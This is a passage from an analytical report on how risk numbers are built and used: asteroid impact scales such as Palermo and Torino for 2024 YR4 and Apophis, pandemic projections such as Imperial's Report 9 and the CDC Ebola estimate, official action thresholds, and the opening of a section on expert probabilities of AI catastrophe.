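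Palermo value = log10 [ P / (f × T) ]

In the Palermo scale formula, P is the impact probability and T is the number of years until the possible impact. The background frequency, f, is the expected number of impacts per year with at least the same energy. Chesley and colleagues estimated it as f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8), where E is the energy in megatons of TNT. A value of 0 means that the asteroid is as likely to hit as the whole background population of objects with at least the same impact energy is over the same period. Each step of 1 up or down makes the impact ten times more or less likely relative to that background.

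*Astronomy* put the energy of a 2024 YR4 impact at 7.7 megatons. Raising 7.7 to the power 0.8 gives 5.12, and dividing 0.03 by 5.12 gives 0.00586 impacts of at least this energy per year, or about one every 170 years. At the peak on 18 February 2025, the possible impact was 7.84 years away, so the background chance over that period was 0.00586 × 7.84, or about 4.6%. Dividing NASA's impact probability of 3.1% by 4.6% gives 0.67, and the logarithm of 0.67 gives a Palermo rating of −0.17. ESA's probability of 2.8% gives −0.22. ESA's *Newsletter March 2025* (2025) reports a peak of −0.20.

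So 2024 YR4 was, at worst, about two-thirds as likely to hit Earth by December 2032 as all other asteroids of its size or larger put together. ESA concluded that the case was "not so unusual", since an asteroid this big should hit Earth every few centuries.

That conclusion depends on the background frequency. The formula implies a 10-megaton impact about every 210 years, but the National Research Council's table gives one every 2,000. Chesley and colleagues fitted the formula to figures that Chapman and Morrison published in 1994, which come largely from lunar craters. With the Council's frequency, the value for 2024 YR4 would be about +0.8, or six times the background risk. The Council acknowledged that explosions like the one over Tunguska might happen every few hundred years, so the real gap may be smaller. Anyone with the same inputs can reproduce a Palermo value, but whether 2024 YR4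 was more or less dangerous than the background is less certain than the value's two decimal places imply.

The Palermo value depends heavily on the time left before the possible impact. If 2024 YR4 had still had a 3.1% chance of hitting one year before the possible impact, its value would have been about +0.7. Chesley and colleagues considered a much more distant impact by the large asteroid Eros, which has roughly a one in a million chance of hitting Earth about a million years from now. Its expected energy (probability multiplied by energy) is 160 megatons, far more than for 2024 YR4, but its Palermo value is −3.9 because so many other asteroids will have hit by then.

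The Palermo scale's developers suggested that possible impacts rated above 0 should come to the public's attention, and that those between −2 and 0 should be of moderate public interest. They did not intend the scale for the public. The World Wide Words entry *Palermo scale* criticised it for giving newspapers "yet another incomprehensible number" and for using negative values, which seemed to imply a less than zero chance of impact.

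ESA's newsletter lists every object that has passed −0.50. These are the top five:

| Asteroid | Possible impact | Peak Palermo value | Torino level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apophis | 2029 | +1.07 | 4 |
| 2002 NT7 | 2019 | +0.18 | 1 |
| 1950 DA | 2880 | +0.17 | Not defined |
| 2024 YR4 | 2032 | −0.20 | 3 |
| 2004 VD17 | 2102 | −0.23 | 2 |

The Torino and Palermo scales rank 2002 NT7 and 2024 YR4 differently. ESA says that 2024 YR4 ranks lower on the Palermo scale than earlier cases mostly because it is smaller.

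### Scares and revisions

Binzel began thinking about a rating system in the early 1990s. In 1992 he described it over dinner to Carl Sagan and Louis Friedman, co-founders of the Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration. Friedman eventually persuaded him to publish his preliminary ideas in the society's magazine in 1995, and he prepared a formal version for a United Nations conference. *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* (Rayl, 2005) reports that people discussed the idea but it did not catch on.

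With the observations they had by early March 1998, astronomers could not rule out that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about 1.7 kilometres wide, would hit Earth on one of several dates between 2039 and 2048. The most likely impact, in 2040, had a chance of about 1 in 50,000. Chesley and colleagues later put its energy at 240,000 megatons, enough in their view for a global catastrophe. Astronomers then found the asteroid in archival images, which let them calculate its orbit well enough to rule out all of these dates. The 2040 date has since been rated 1 on the Torino scale and −0.45 on the Palermo scale, but neither scale existed in 1998, and astronomers had no agreed way of telling the public how much to worry about a 1 in 50,000 chance of a global catastrophe.

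In 1999 Binzel presented a reworked version at a workshop in Turin, and a working group of the International Astronomical Union adopted it. The scale soon frightened people. Level 1 was originally described as "events meriting careful monitoring". Astronomers meant that they should keep tracking the object, but Binzel found that the public thought scientists were worried.

In July 2002, astronomers calculated a small chance that the asteroid 2002 NT7 would hit Earth on 1 February 2019. Technical websites posted the calculation without announcement, along with a Palermo value just above zero. On the Torino scale the asteroid was near the boundary between 0 and 1, which meant no cause for concern. According to Mulligan and Chapman's *Communicating about Cosmic Catastrophes*, some news organisations reported that an asteroid had scored above zero on the Palermo scale for the first time, though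 the scale was only about a year old. CNN switched to the Torino rating within hours, they write, but the coverage remained confusing. According to ESA's list, 1950 DA had already reached +0.17 that April, so NT7 was not the first. A few days of further observations ruled out an impact.

Mulligan and Chapman blame the scare partly on astronomers having two scales in circulation. That seems right, but Rayl's account doesn't mention the Palermo value, only a reporter who found NASA's calculations and spread the story that the asteroid was on a collision course. A journalist could have written that story from the date alone. Mulligan and Chapman suggested keeping the Torino scale for the public and calculating its levels by adding 2.5 to the Palermo value and rounding. On ESA's figures, this would have put NT7 at level 3 instead of level 1, which is unlikely to have calmed the public.

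Astronomers also debated whether to publish early calculations, and some wanted to wait for more data. The International Astronomical Union's working group, with Binzel as its secretary, decided in favor of publishing the calculations after at least a few days of checking, because the public paid for astronomers' work. Binzel accepted that many reporters would call each threat that disappeared a mistake.

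The highest rating so far came in December 2004, for an asteroid about 335 metres wide, later named Apophis. Its chance of hitting Earth on 13 April 2029 peaked at 2.7%, which put it at level 4 on the Torino scale and at about twelve times the background risk on the Palermo scale. Further tracking ruled out an impact on that date.

Brian Marsden of the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics already disliked the Torino scale, and the Apophis case strengthened his view. He complained that the scale's numbers had jumped "all over the place from day to day". *Impact risk scale revised* (Adler, 2005) describes Marsden's alternative, the Purgatorio Ratio, which divides the length of time astronomers have tracked an object by the time until its first possible impact. Marsden said that a possible impact with a ratio below 0.01 was of no conceivable interest.

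His rule would have kept 2024 YR4 out of the news for about four weeks. Its earliest image dates from 25 December 2024, so the ratio passed 0.01 around 23 January 2025, four days before the estimated probability passed 1%. But the rule would not have prevented the probability from falling from 3.1% to 0.28% in two days, when the ratio was nearly 0.02.

Astronomers published new wording for the Torino scale around the end of 2004, without changing its calculations or colours, and publicised it the following April. Level 1 became "a routine discovery", and the yellow levels, which had been "meriting concern", became "meriting attention by astronomers". The descriptions of levels 1 to 4 now state that new observations will probably lower the object to level 0. Binzel had followed the criticism that the American terrorism alert system did not tell people what to do or when to worry, and he tried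 to fix the same problem in his own scale.

### 2024 YR4 and the Moon

2024 YR4 was the first object since Apophis to reach level 3. ESA advised its European partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact also means a 99% chance of no impact. NASA held back maps of where the asteroid might land, but an amateur posted one, and a newspaper redrew it to include countries that were not on the original. Borzych thinks most reports were accurate and a small fraction were sensationalist, though he wrote his review for NASA, and it partly assessed how well NASA had handled the press. He also notes that journalists kept asking why the probability changed, which the 2005 wording was supposed to make clear.

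In Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'*, Binzel said that it was "perfectly natural" for the odds to bounce around, and that level 3 meant scientists expected them to end at zero. The article concluded that the scale had predicted the outcome. That gives the scale too much credit, since a prediction that a 3% threat will go away will be right 97 times out of 100.

Astronomers had ruled out an impact on Earth, but not one on the Moon. In early March 2025 ESA put the chance of a lunar impact at about 1%. Measurements from the James Webb Space Telescope raised it to 3.8% that spring and to 4.3% in June. Neither scale covers lunar impacts, and Borzych notes that NASA's planetary defence office had no instructions to monitor them. By June the asteroid was too faint to observe, and most people expected no answer until 2028.

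ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* describes how astronomers found two short periods in February 2026 when the Webb telescope might be able to see the asteroid against stars whose positions they knew very precisely. Webb did see it, and in March NASA (2026) announced that the asteroid would miss the lunar surface by about 21,200 kilometres. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) gives its diameter as about 61 metres and states that the February observations rule out an impact on Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

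The two observations came from JWST, which was not built for this purpose. According to *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026), small asteroids are far more common than large ones and quickly become too faint for telescopes on the ground, so astronomers may need a space telescope to determine the risk in time.

### What triggers official action

Two international bodies respond to threatening asteroids, and the United Nations committee on outer space endorses both. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories and space agencies and issues warnings. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), a forum of national space agencies, recommends what to do in space, such as sending a spacecraft to deflect the asteroid. A report to one of the committee's subcommittees in 2017 set out their thresholds:

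- IAWN warns of a possible impact if the probability is above 1% and the object is larger than about 10 metres.
- SMPAG should start planning possible missions if the probability is above 1%, the object is larger than about 50 metres and the impact would happen within 50 years.

Level 3 on the Torino scale also starts at 1%, so 2024 YR4 reached level 3 at the same time as both thresholds. But a 15-metre asteroid with a 5% chance of impact would call for an IAWN warning, although it would rate 0 on the Torino scale, as would an object like the one that exploded over Chelyabinsk.

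A fixed 1% threshold also doesn't account for severity once an object is above the minimum size. An asteroid a kilometre wide with a 0.5% chance of hitting would fall below both thresholds, though its expected death toll would be much higher than that of 2024 YR4. The thresholds wouldn't require astronomers to tell governments about it, though they surely would anyway.

On 27 January 2025, the three monitoring systems agreed that the probability that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth had passed 1%. The following evening, NASA notified its own leaders, the White House, the emergency management agency, the Space Force and the State Department, with the words "This is not an exercise." On 29 January, IAWN formally notified SMPAG and the UN's space office, which it had never done outside an exercise. The UN office informed member states the next day.

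SMPAG met on 5 February and decided that it was "premature to develop specific recommendations for space missions". It planned to reconsider around the end of April, when the asteroid would be fading from view, or earlier if the threat grew. The thresholds are guidance, so the group was free to wait. Both NASA and SMPAG expected most of the useful data to have arrived by then and thought waiting would lose little time.

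This worked out well, but it was something of a gamble. If the probability had stayed above 1%, astronomers would have had to wait until 2028 to refine it, four years before the possible impact. NASA engineers later found that a spacecraft sent to examine the asteroid could in theory launch in December 2025 and arrive in February 2027. Brent Barbee, who led the analysis, said that nobody could prepare such a mission that fast with current technology. Waiting three months would have used up a large part of the eleven months available.

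### Did the Torino scale win credibility?

The Torino scale is probably the best-known part of this system, but the dates mostly don't support the idea that it persuaded governments to take asteroids seriously, so they give little reason to expect as much from a similar scale for AI. NASA set up its search programme at Congress's direction in 1998, a year before astronomers adopted the scale. Congress ordered the search for 140-metre asteroids in 2005, after the scale existed, but took that target from a study of casualties and costs. By then, astronomers had had to reword the scale because it had alarmed people.

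IAWN was founded in 2013, after the Chelyabinsk explosion in February of that year. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the explosion helped bring this about. The injuries and broken windows may have done more to persuade governments than any rating could, and the Torino scale would have given that asteroid a 0. The two bodies' thresholds, which appeared four years later, used probabilities, sizes and dates directly.

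In its early years, the scale may have reduced NASA's credibility. Donald Yeomans, who managed NASA's near-Earth object programme, told Adler that the warnings had undermined the agency's credibility because people saw it "predict" an impact and withdraw the prediction the next day. He cited no surveys or budgets to support this impression. Congress extended NASA's search later the same year, so any loss of credibility there can't have been severe, although Congress then failed to provide enough money.

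The scale has proved useful to astronomers as a prompt to observe an asteroid while they can, a use that Binzel's critics did not foresee. Astronomers at NASA's infrared telescope in Hawaii could have studied 2024 YR4 until 2 January 2025, but they missed the chance because they had not heard that it had reached level 1. The chance to observe it with the Goldstone radar in California had passed by about 29 December, before it reached that level. Lance Benner, a radar specialist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, thought that the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico could probably have settled early on whether the asteroid would hit Earth, but the telescope had collapsed in 2020. When another asteroid, 2025 FA22, reached level 1 in April 2025, IAWN tried out an automatic alert.

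Officials could rely on rules they had agreed in advance. The Trump administration took office on 20 January 2025, and Borzych notes that its new staff did not know the notification procedures. A 2017 policy directive required NASA to send them the warning, and it did so on 28 January.

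## Pandemic models as a source of official numbers

Like astronomers, epidemiologists produce two kinds of number. A recurrence estimate gives the chance of a pandemic of a certain severity in an average year, much as an impact frequency does for asteroids. A scenario projection gives how many people would fall ill or die from a particular disease under stated assumptions, which often include that nobody does anything to stop it.

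Officials have used disease projections far more, but these are harder to defend afterwards because governments ask for them in order to prevent the projected outcome. An asteroid's orbit, by contrast, doesn't change with what people do in a given week.

### How often pandemics recur

*Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) estimated that influenza pandemics kill an average of 720,000 people a year. Like the figure of 91 deaths a year from asteroids, this is a long-run average. The method comes from insurers, who calculate the probability that a year's losses will exceed each possible level. If a pandemic that kills at least a certain share of humanity has a 1% chance of occurring each year, its return time is 100 years. Adding up the probabilities across all levels of severity gives the average number of deaths per year.

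Fan and colleagues had six moderate pandemics since the 1700s to work from, each of which killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population, equivalent to 2 to 6 million people today. The only severe pandemic they had was the one that began in 1918, which killed at least 20 million of the world's 1.83 billion people, or 1.1%. The true toll was probably much higher, because 14 million of those recorded deaths were in India, which had only 18% of the world's population. Fan and colleagues settled on an average of 0.93 deaths a year per 10,000 people from severe pandemics and 0.05 from moderate ones. In a world of about 7.35 billion people, that comes to 720,000 deaths a year, about 95% of them from severe pandemics, for which 1918 was the only historical example.

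The estimate also depends on the fat tail of the fitted curve, meaning that probability falls slowly as severity rises. At the severe end, a pandemic ten times as deadly is only about 20 times as rare. If it were ten times as rare or less, the formula would give an infinite average. The paper also cites an earlier estimate that a pandemic like that of 1918 would have killed 21 to 33 million people in 2015, with a return time of 100 to 200 years, or an average of 105,000 to 330,000 deaths a year. The paper reports similar values from its own model, so roughly half or more of its 720,000 deaths a year must come from pandemics deadlier than a modern 1918.

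Fan and colleagues put the expected loss from pandemics at about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of global income. Lost income accounts for only about 16% of this. The rest is the value of the lives lost, which economists infer from the money people accept in return for small increases in their risk of death. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this method is controversial.

In 2021 the hydrologist Marco Marani and colleagues analyzed a longer record, covering four centuries of epidemics, in *Intensity and Frequency of Extreme Novel Epidemics*. They too found a fat tail. They estimated that a person has about a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in their lifetime, and thought this might double in the coming decades. They also found that the rate of epidemics has varied widely over time, so epidemiologists can't safely assume a steady rate the way astronomers do for asteroid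 impacts.

Pandemic estimates also depend on the choice of reference class. Fan and colleagues covered only influenza, and cited modelling suggesting that influenza was likely to cause most pandemic deaths. Two years later a coronavirus caused the next great pandemic. More recent work tries to rely less on the historical record. According to *Global health 2050*, a 2024 report on health policy, Madhav and colleagues simulated tens of thousands of possible respiratory pandemics, from the first human infection onwards, using biological as well as historical data.

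### What "no countermeasures" means

The best-known scenario projection is Report 9, which a team at Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything to slow the virus. The British figure is easy to reproduce roughly:

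deaths = population × share infected × share of infected people who die

In the team's model, 81% of Great Britain's roughly 65 million people caught the virus and 0.9% of those infected died, which gives about 474,000 deaths. Rounding could account for most of the difference from the team's own estimate, since a fatality rate of 0.94% would give 495,000.

The 81% follows mainly from the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects when nobody is immune. The team assumed it was 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan. In the simplest model, in which everyone mixes at random, the infected share z satisfies z = 1 − e^(−2.4z), which gives 88%. The Imperial model gives a lower figure, probably because its simulated people meet mostly at home, at school, at work and near where they live, so more of each patient's contacts have already been infected.

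Estimating the fatality rate was harder, because testing missed many mild infections. An appraisal by Oxford's CEBM, *Impact assessment of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality* (2020), gives a crude death rate of 3.67% among Chinese cases, or 1.4% after allowing for missed cases. Ferguson and colleagues counted all infections, including those without symptoms, and adjusted for the ages of the British population to get 0.9%. Their range was 0.4% to 1.4%, which gives 210,000 to 740,000 deaths in the rough formula, though most people heard only the figure of 510,000.

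The "no countermeasures" scenario assumed that the government imposed no restrictions and that people carried on as normal despite the deaths. Ferguson and colleagues called this unlikely in the sentence that introduced the projection, and said elsewhere that people would very probably change their behaviour without any orders. They used the scenario as a baseline for estimating each policy's effect.

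A projection of this kind describes only what happens if people don't act, so a lower death toll after they act doesn't refute it. This defence is fair, but a modeller whose figure was ten times too high could also use it. Critics can still check the projection's components. A large antibody survey in England, also run from Imperial College, later put the fatality rate in the first wave at about 0.9%. In June 2020 Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher, ran the team's released code and got results that matched the report's. This showed that others could reproduce the calculation, but not that its assumptions were right.

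### Bird flu in 2005

From late 2003, H5N1 avian influenza killed poultry across Asia and infected some people who handled the birds. Scientists feared that it would start to spread between humans. The World Health Organization (WHO) had been estimating that a pandemic could kill 2 to 7 million people, but in November 2004 its regional director for the Western Pacific said the toll could be 20 to 50 million, or even 100 million. CIDRAP's *Scale of flu pandemic not predictable, WHO says* (2004) lists other estimates, including 177 million from Michael Osterholm, who directs the research centre that publishes CIDRAP. One medical researcher estimated a billion by assuming that the 72% death rate among confirmed human cases would persist. The head of WHO's influenza programme rejected this as unscientific because doctors had probably missed milder cases.

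WHO responded that nobody could narrow the range until a pandemic began. Historians disputed the tolls of past pandemics. The world had better nutrition and health care in 2004 than in 1918, but also more international travel. Nobody knew how deadly the new virus would be or whom it would affect, and the toll would depend on how well countries prepared.

On 29 September 2005 David Nabarro, the UN's new coordinator for avian and human influenza, told reporters that he was not at liberty to predict numbers. He then said, without giving a method, that the range of deaths "could be anything from 5 to 150 million" (United Nations, *Press Conference by UN System Senior Coordinator for Avian, Human Influenza*, 2005). He said that preparation over the next few months would decide which end of the range the pandemic came closer to.

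WHO distanced itself from Nabarro the next day. In The Irish Times' *WHO dismisses claim flu pandemic could kill 150m*, its spokesman Dick Thompson called an American study's estimate of 2 to 7.4 million deaths "the most reasoned position", and doubted that Nabarro would say anything similar to his earlier claim again. Thompson also said that "you could pick almost any number" because it was all guesswork, which was honest but undermined WHO's figure as much as Nabarro's. Osterholm had already argued that the low range wasn't realistic, because by his count ordinary flu killed about 1.8 million people every two years.

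Donors did not seem to mind, and at a conference in Beijing in January 2006 they pledged $1.9 billion, according to UN News' *UN bird flu coordinator hails ‘brilliant’ pledges of $1.9 billion*. Nabarro had asked for $1.4 billion. By then the virus had killed 79 people and destroyed poultry flocks in many countries, and these losses may have persuaded donors more than any projection did. H5N1 did not become a human pandemic, and by 2010 the confirmed human death toll was just under 300.

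### Swine flu in 2009

WHO next ran into difficulty because it had no severity estimate. In April 2009 doctors in Mexico and the United States identified a new H1N1 influenza virus. WHO ranked pandemic threats in six phases, and the highest, phase 6, depended on how widely a virus was spreading, regardless of how many people it killed. On 11 June Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, declared phase 6 and said she expected the pandemic to be of moderate severity.

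Governments had planned for a pandemic like that of 1918, and some had contracts to buy vaccine once WHO declared a pandemic. France ordered 94 million doses but vaccinated less than a tenth of its population. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO and national authorities of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear. Critics also noted that in May 2009 WHO had removed a phrase about "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a description of pandemics on its website. WHO replied that the phrase had never been part of its formal definition.

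Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths from the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, and researchers later estimated that it killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. In 2004 WHO had said that a pandemic would kill 2 to 7 million people "even in the best case scenarios". The low end of that range was more than three times the top of the later estimate.

In WHO's defence, severity is hard to know early in an outbreak. Hospitals see the worst cases first, so early death rates look too high, as they had for H5N1. In 2011, an independent review led by the physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticised the lack of a consistent measure of severity. The six phases had left severity out, a mistake the Torino scale avoids by combining likelihood with damage. WHO has since replaced the phases and assesses severity separately.

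### Ebola in 2014

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa provided the clearest test of a scenario projection. In August 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked Martin Meltzer, an economist who leads its disease modelling, how bad the epidemic could get. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) projected 550,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed. Multiplying this by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases gave 1.4 million.

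Meltzer and colleagues' model was a spreadsheet that anyone could download. It assumed that a patient without effective isolation infected 0.3 people a day, compared with 0.02 for a patient in a treatment unit and 0.03 for one in a safer home or community setting. It also assumed that patients were infectious for six days, so someone without isolation infected 1.8 people on average. In late August only about 18% of Liberian patients were in either of the safer groups, so the average patient infected about 1.5 others. With roughly ten days between rounds of infection, cases would double about every 17 days. The team found that reported cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days.

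Their target for control comes from the same arithmetic. If 70% of patients were in the safer groups, the average patient would infect about 0.65 others, and the epidemic would shrink about as fast as it had grown.

Meltzer and colleagues reached 550,000 by extending the growth almost five months beyond their data. They expected about 8,000 reported cases by the end of September. If cases then doubled every 20 days, there would be about 390,000 by 20 January, and if they doubled every 18 days, about 600,000. A two-day difference in doubling time, too small to measure reliably, therefore raised the total by about half. They themselves suggested that three months might be a more appropriate limit. The factor of 2.5 came from comparing the model's estimate of hospital beds in use on one day with experts' opinion of the real number.

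The Security Council adopted Resolution 2177, which called Ebola a threat to international peace and security, on 18 September 2014, five days before the CDC released its projection of up to 1.4 million cases, according to Sheridan (2014), in *US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015*. The dates therefore don't support the idea that the projection made the UN act. The Council had already heard other numbers. In the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014), Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon said that cases were doubling every three weeks and that the response had to be about 20 times larger. Nabarro, by then the UN's coordinator for Ebola, also briefed the Council and called the growth exponential. The resolution had 130 co-sponsors, the most ever.

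American officials may have known of the CDC's estimates earlier. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues write in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* that the models were in use by early September and were among the factors behind the recommendation to increase aid rapidly. The United States had announced a large operation before the Council met. By March 2015 ten countries had given about $2.2 billion, almost half of it American. Keiji Fukuda of WHO, a former colleague of Meltzer's, said that the CDC report "galvanized countries", according to Risk and Resilience Hub. His claim is plausible for the money given after 23 September.

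Only about 21,000 cases had occurred by mid-January. The Salt Lake Tribune's *CDC’s top disease modeler courts controversy* (2015) described the estimate as 65 times worse than the outcome. That overstates the error, because it compares a figure corrected for underreporting with uncorrected counts, which also seem to include Guinea. The like-for-like ratio is about 30. The original projection was far too high for Liberia but too low for Sierra Leone. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) gives the projection for 27 December as 226,000 cases in Liberia and 7,600 in Sierra Leone. Liberia had reported 8,012 cases by then, and Sierra Leone 9,409.

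The CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) says that the September estimates described what could happen if nobody acted, and that people then acted. This explanation is incomplete, because Liberia's weekly cases peaked at about 600 in mid-September, before the CDC published its warning and before most of the promised aid could have arrived. Earlier aid and changes that Liberians made themselves, such as safer burials, probably turned the epidemic there. In Sierra Leone, which also received aid, cases exceeded the projection. The CDC's next projection, made in January with better data, was about 15,700 reported cases in Sierra Leone by 20 March if nothing changed further. The country had about 14,100 cases in the whole epidemic.

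WHO more cautiously projected only to early November and did not correct for unreported cases, arriving at about 20,000 cases in the three countries. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ebola virus* quotes the demographer Stéphane Helleringer, who noted that the CDC assumed an incubation period of about six days, while WHO's data from West Africa showed twelve. He also said that health agencies have an incentive to estimate high, because a response looks more effective against a scenario of 1.4 million cases than against one of 20,000.

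Tom Frieden, the CDC's director, more or less confirmed the incentive when he said such high projections were meant to catch the world's attention. The agency's *Questions and Answers* (2014) called the estimates "a warning and a call to action" and said it could not guarantee their accuracy. David Ozonoff, an environmental health professor at Boston University, objected that an estimate meant to motivate people is not a scientific one. Aaron King, a modeller at the University of Michigan, thought people lose confidence in public health when officials raise false alarms. Lone Simonsen, a former CDC researcher, suggested in KSL's version of the story that the agency work more closely with academic modellers. Some people wanted an outside body to do the modelling, which is close to what Kent proposed for collider experiments.

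Meltzer said "I am not sorry" and argued that politicians need one number. He quoted President Lyndon Johnson, who supposedly told an economist that "ranges are for cattle". But Meltzer's paper had given a range, from 550,000 to 1.4 million, and according to the end of its abstract, the higher projections would become very unlikely as aid arrived. News organisations mostly led with the top figure. The World Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, said in a Wall Street Journal video that if the CDC's scenarios came true, they could mean the "potential meltdown of this continent". Columbia Journalism Review criticised the press for building stories on such an unreliable projection.

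Meltzer has a good case for the part of the model that mattered most to the response. In the model, ordinary measures could end the epidemic without a vaccine if they reached enough patients, and each month of delay would roughly triple the daily cases at the peak. A worst-case projection of 100,000 would have supported the same decisions.

### Report 9 and the British lockdown

Report 9 had more influence on policy than any of these, but the 510,000 deaths were probably not the reason. Ferguson and colleagues compared mitigation, which slows an epidemic, with suppression, which reduces the reproduction number to below 1 so that cases fall. For a reproduction number of 2.4, their main results for Great Britain were:

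| Policy | Deaths | Peak demand for critical care beds |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasures | 510,000 | Over 30 times capacity |
| Best mitigation: isolating cases and their households, distancing over-70s | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression: isolating cases and their households, distancing everyone | 85,000–98,000 over two years | About twice capacity |
| Suppression with schools and universities closed as well | 8,700–39,000 over two years | Within capacity |

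The ranges for suppression depend on how many patients are in intensive care when the government acts. The British government had been planning to mitigate. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had concluded only in the previous few days that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals, after data from Italy and Britain doubled their estimate of the demand for intensive care. A worst case of half a million deaths could support either policy, but a forecast of eight times more patients than hospitals could treat ruled out mitigation. As with the Reactor Safety Study, the comparison was more robust than the headline number, since the ranking of policies barely changed when the team varied the reproduction number and the fatality rate.

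On the day the report was published, Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked people to stop non-essential contact, and a week later he ordered a lockdown. Links Medicus' *Impact of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions to Reduce COVID19 Mortality and Healthcare Demand* (2020) lists a CNN headline saying that American and British strategies had shifted after the report. Television was also showing Italian hospitals filling with patients, and several countries had already imposed lockdowns, so the report was not solely responsible for the shift.

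On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that British deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000. Some commentators took this as a retreat from 510,000. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction (2020) pointed to the original article, which made clear that he was allowing for the restrictions and for extra hospital capacity. The two figures rest on different assumptions, so he had not retracted anything. However, the 20,000 was a forecast, and deaths exceeded it within a month. The official count for the United Kingdom passed 100,000 in January 2021 and reached about 160,000 by March 2022. This is more than Ferguson and colleagues had projected for any of their suppression policies at a reproduction number of 2.4, though Britain didn't follow any of them consistently and later variants spread faster.

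Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* also estimates how many lives the restrictions saved in eleven countries up to early May 2020. This number has the same weakness as the 510,000, because it is based on a comparison with an epidemic in which people do nothing to protect themselves, whereas some of those 3.1 million would have stayed at home without an order.

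### Rules for paying out and for declaring an emergency

After the 2014 Ebola epidemic, governments wanted money to arrive sooner next time. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through derivatives. Investors received high interest and agreed to lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. Insurance works only if both sides can identify the risk and price it, requirements that *The possibilities and limits of insurance as governance in insuring pandemics* takes from the economist Howard Kunreuther. The bonds therefore needed payout triggers that nobody could dispute.

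For a coronavirus, twelve weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak before the bonds could pay out. Deaths in poorer countries had to reach a set total, with at least 20 of them in a second country, and cases there had to still be rising. An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because very few died in neighbouring Uganda. The COVID-19 outbreak met the conditions in mid-April 2020, when the world already had more than two million confirmed cases. The bonds and derivatives then paid about $196 million to 64 poor countries. Looser conditions would have released the money sooner, but investors would have demanded more interest. The World Bank dropped its plan for a second issue that summer.

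Governments declare health emergencies without any such triggers. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, a government that detects an unusual outbreak assesses whether its impact on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If the outbreak meets any two of these criteria, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. The director-general then takes advice from a committee of experts and decides whether the outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through international spread and may require a coordinated response.

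Judgement allowed WHO to act on COVID-19 before the bonds were triggered. It declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, when there were 98 known cases and no deaths outside China, so a trigger that required 20 deaths in a second country would not have been met. But judgement can also be slow. WHO declared the West African Ebola epidemic an emergency on 8 August 2014, after nearly 1,000 deaths and weeks after the charity Médecins Sans Frontières had called it out of control. A numerical threshold might have forced an earlier decision, or at least made the delay harder to defend.

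WHO member states amended the International Health Regulations in 2024. The changes took effect for most states in September 2025, but the United States rejected them. The amendments add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely within several countries or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also threaten to exceed health systems' capacity and to cause substantial social or economic disruption, and it must require rapid international action across the whole of government. None of these conditions includes a number of cases or deaths, or a probability. States also adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 without agreeing how likely the next pandemic is.

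## Expert probabilities of AI catastrophe and their spread

Nearly every published probability of an AI catastrophe, known in the field as a p(doom), is subjective, because researchers have no past catastrophes to count and no measured rates to put into a model. Epidemiologists who disagree about a projection, by contrast, can argue over the reproduction number or the death rate. Researchers collect p(doom) estimates through questionnaires and forecasting tournaments, a few philosophers have built them up from step-by-step arguments, and prominent people state them in interviews or on social media.

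Published probabilities of AI catastrophe range from below 0.01% to 99.9%. Some of that range reflects real disagreement about AI. The rest arises because some people use "doom" to mean the death of everyone and others use it to mean the loss of human control, and because some estimates run to 2030, some to 2100 and some have no end date.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group for which Katja Grace surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She invited people who had recently published in leading conferences and journals. According to her *FAQ* for AI Impacts, respondents receive randomly chosen versions of the questions, so only some answer any given question.

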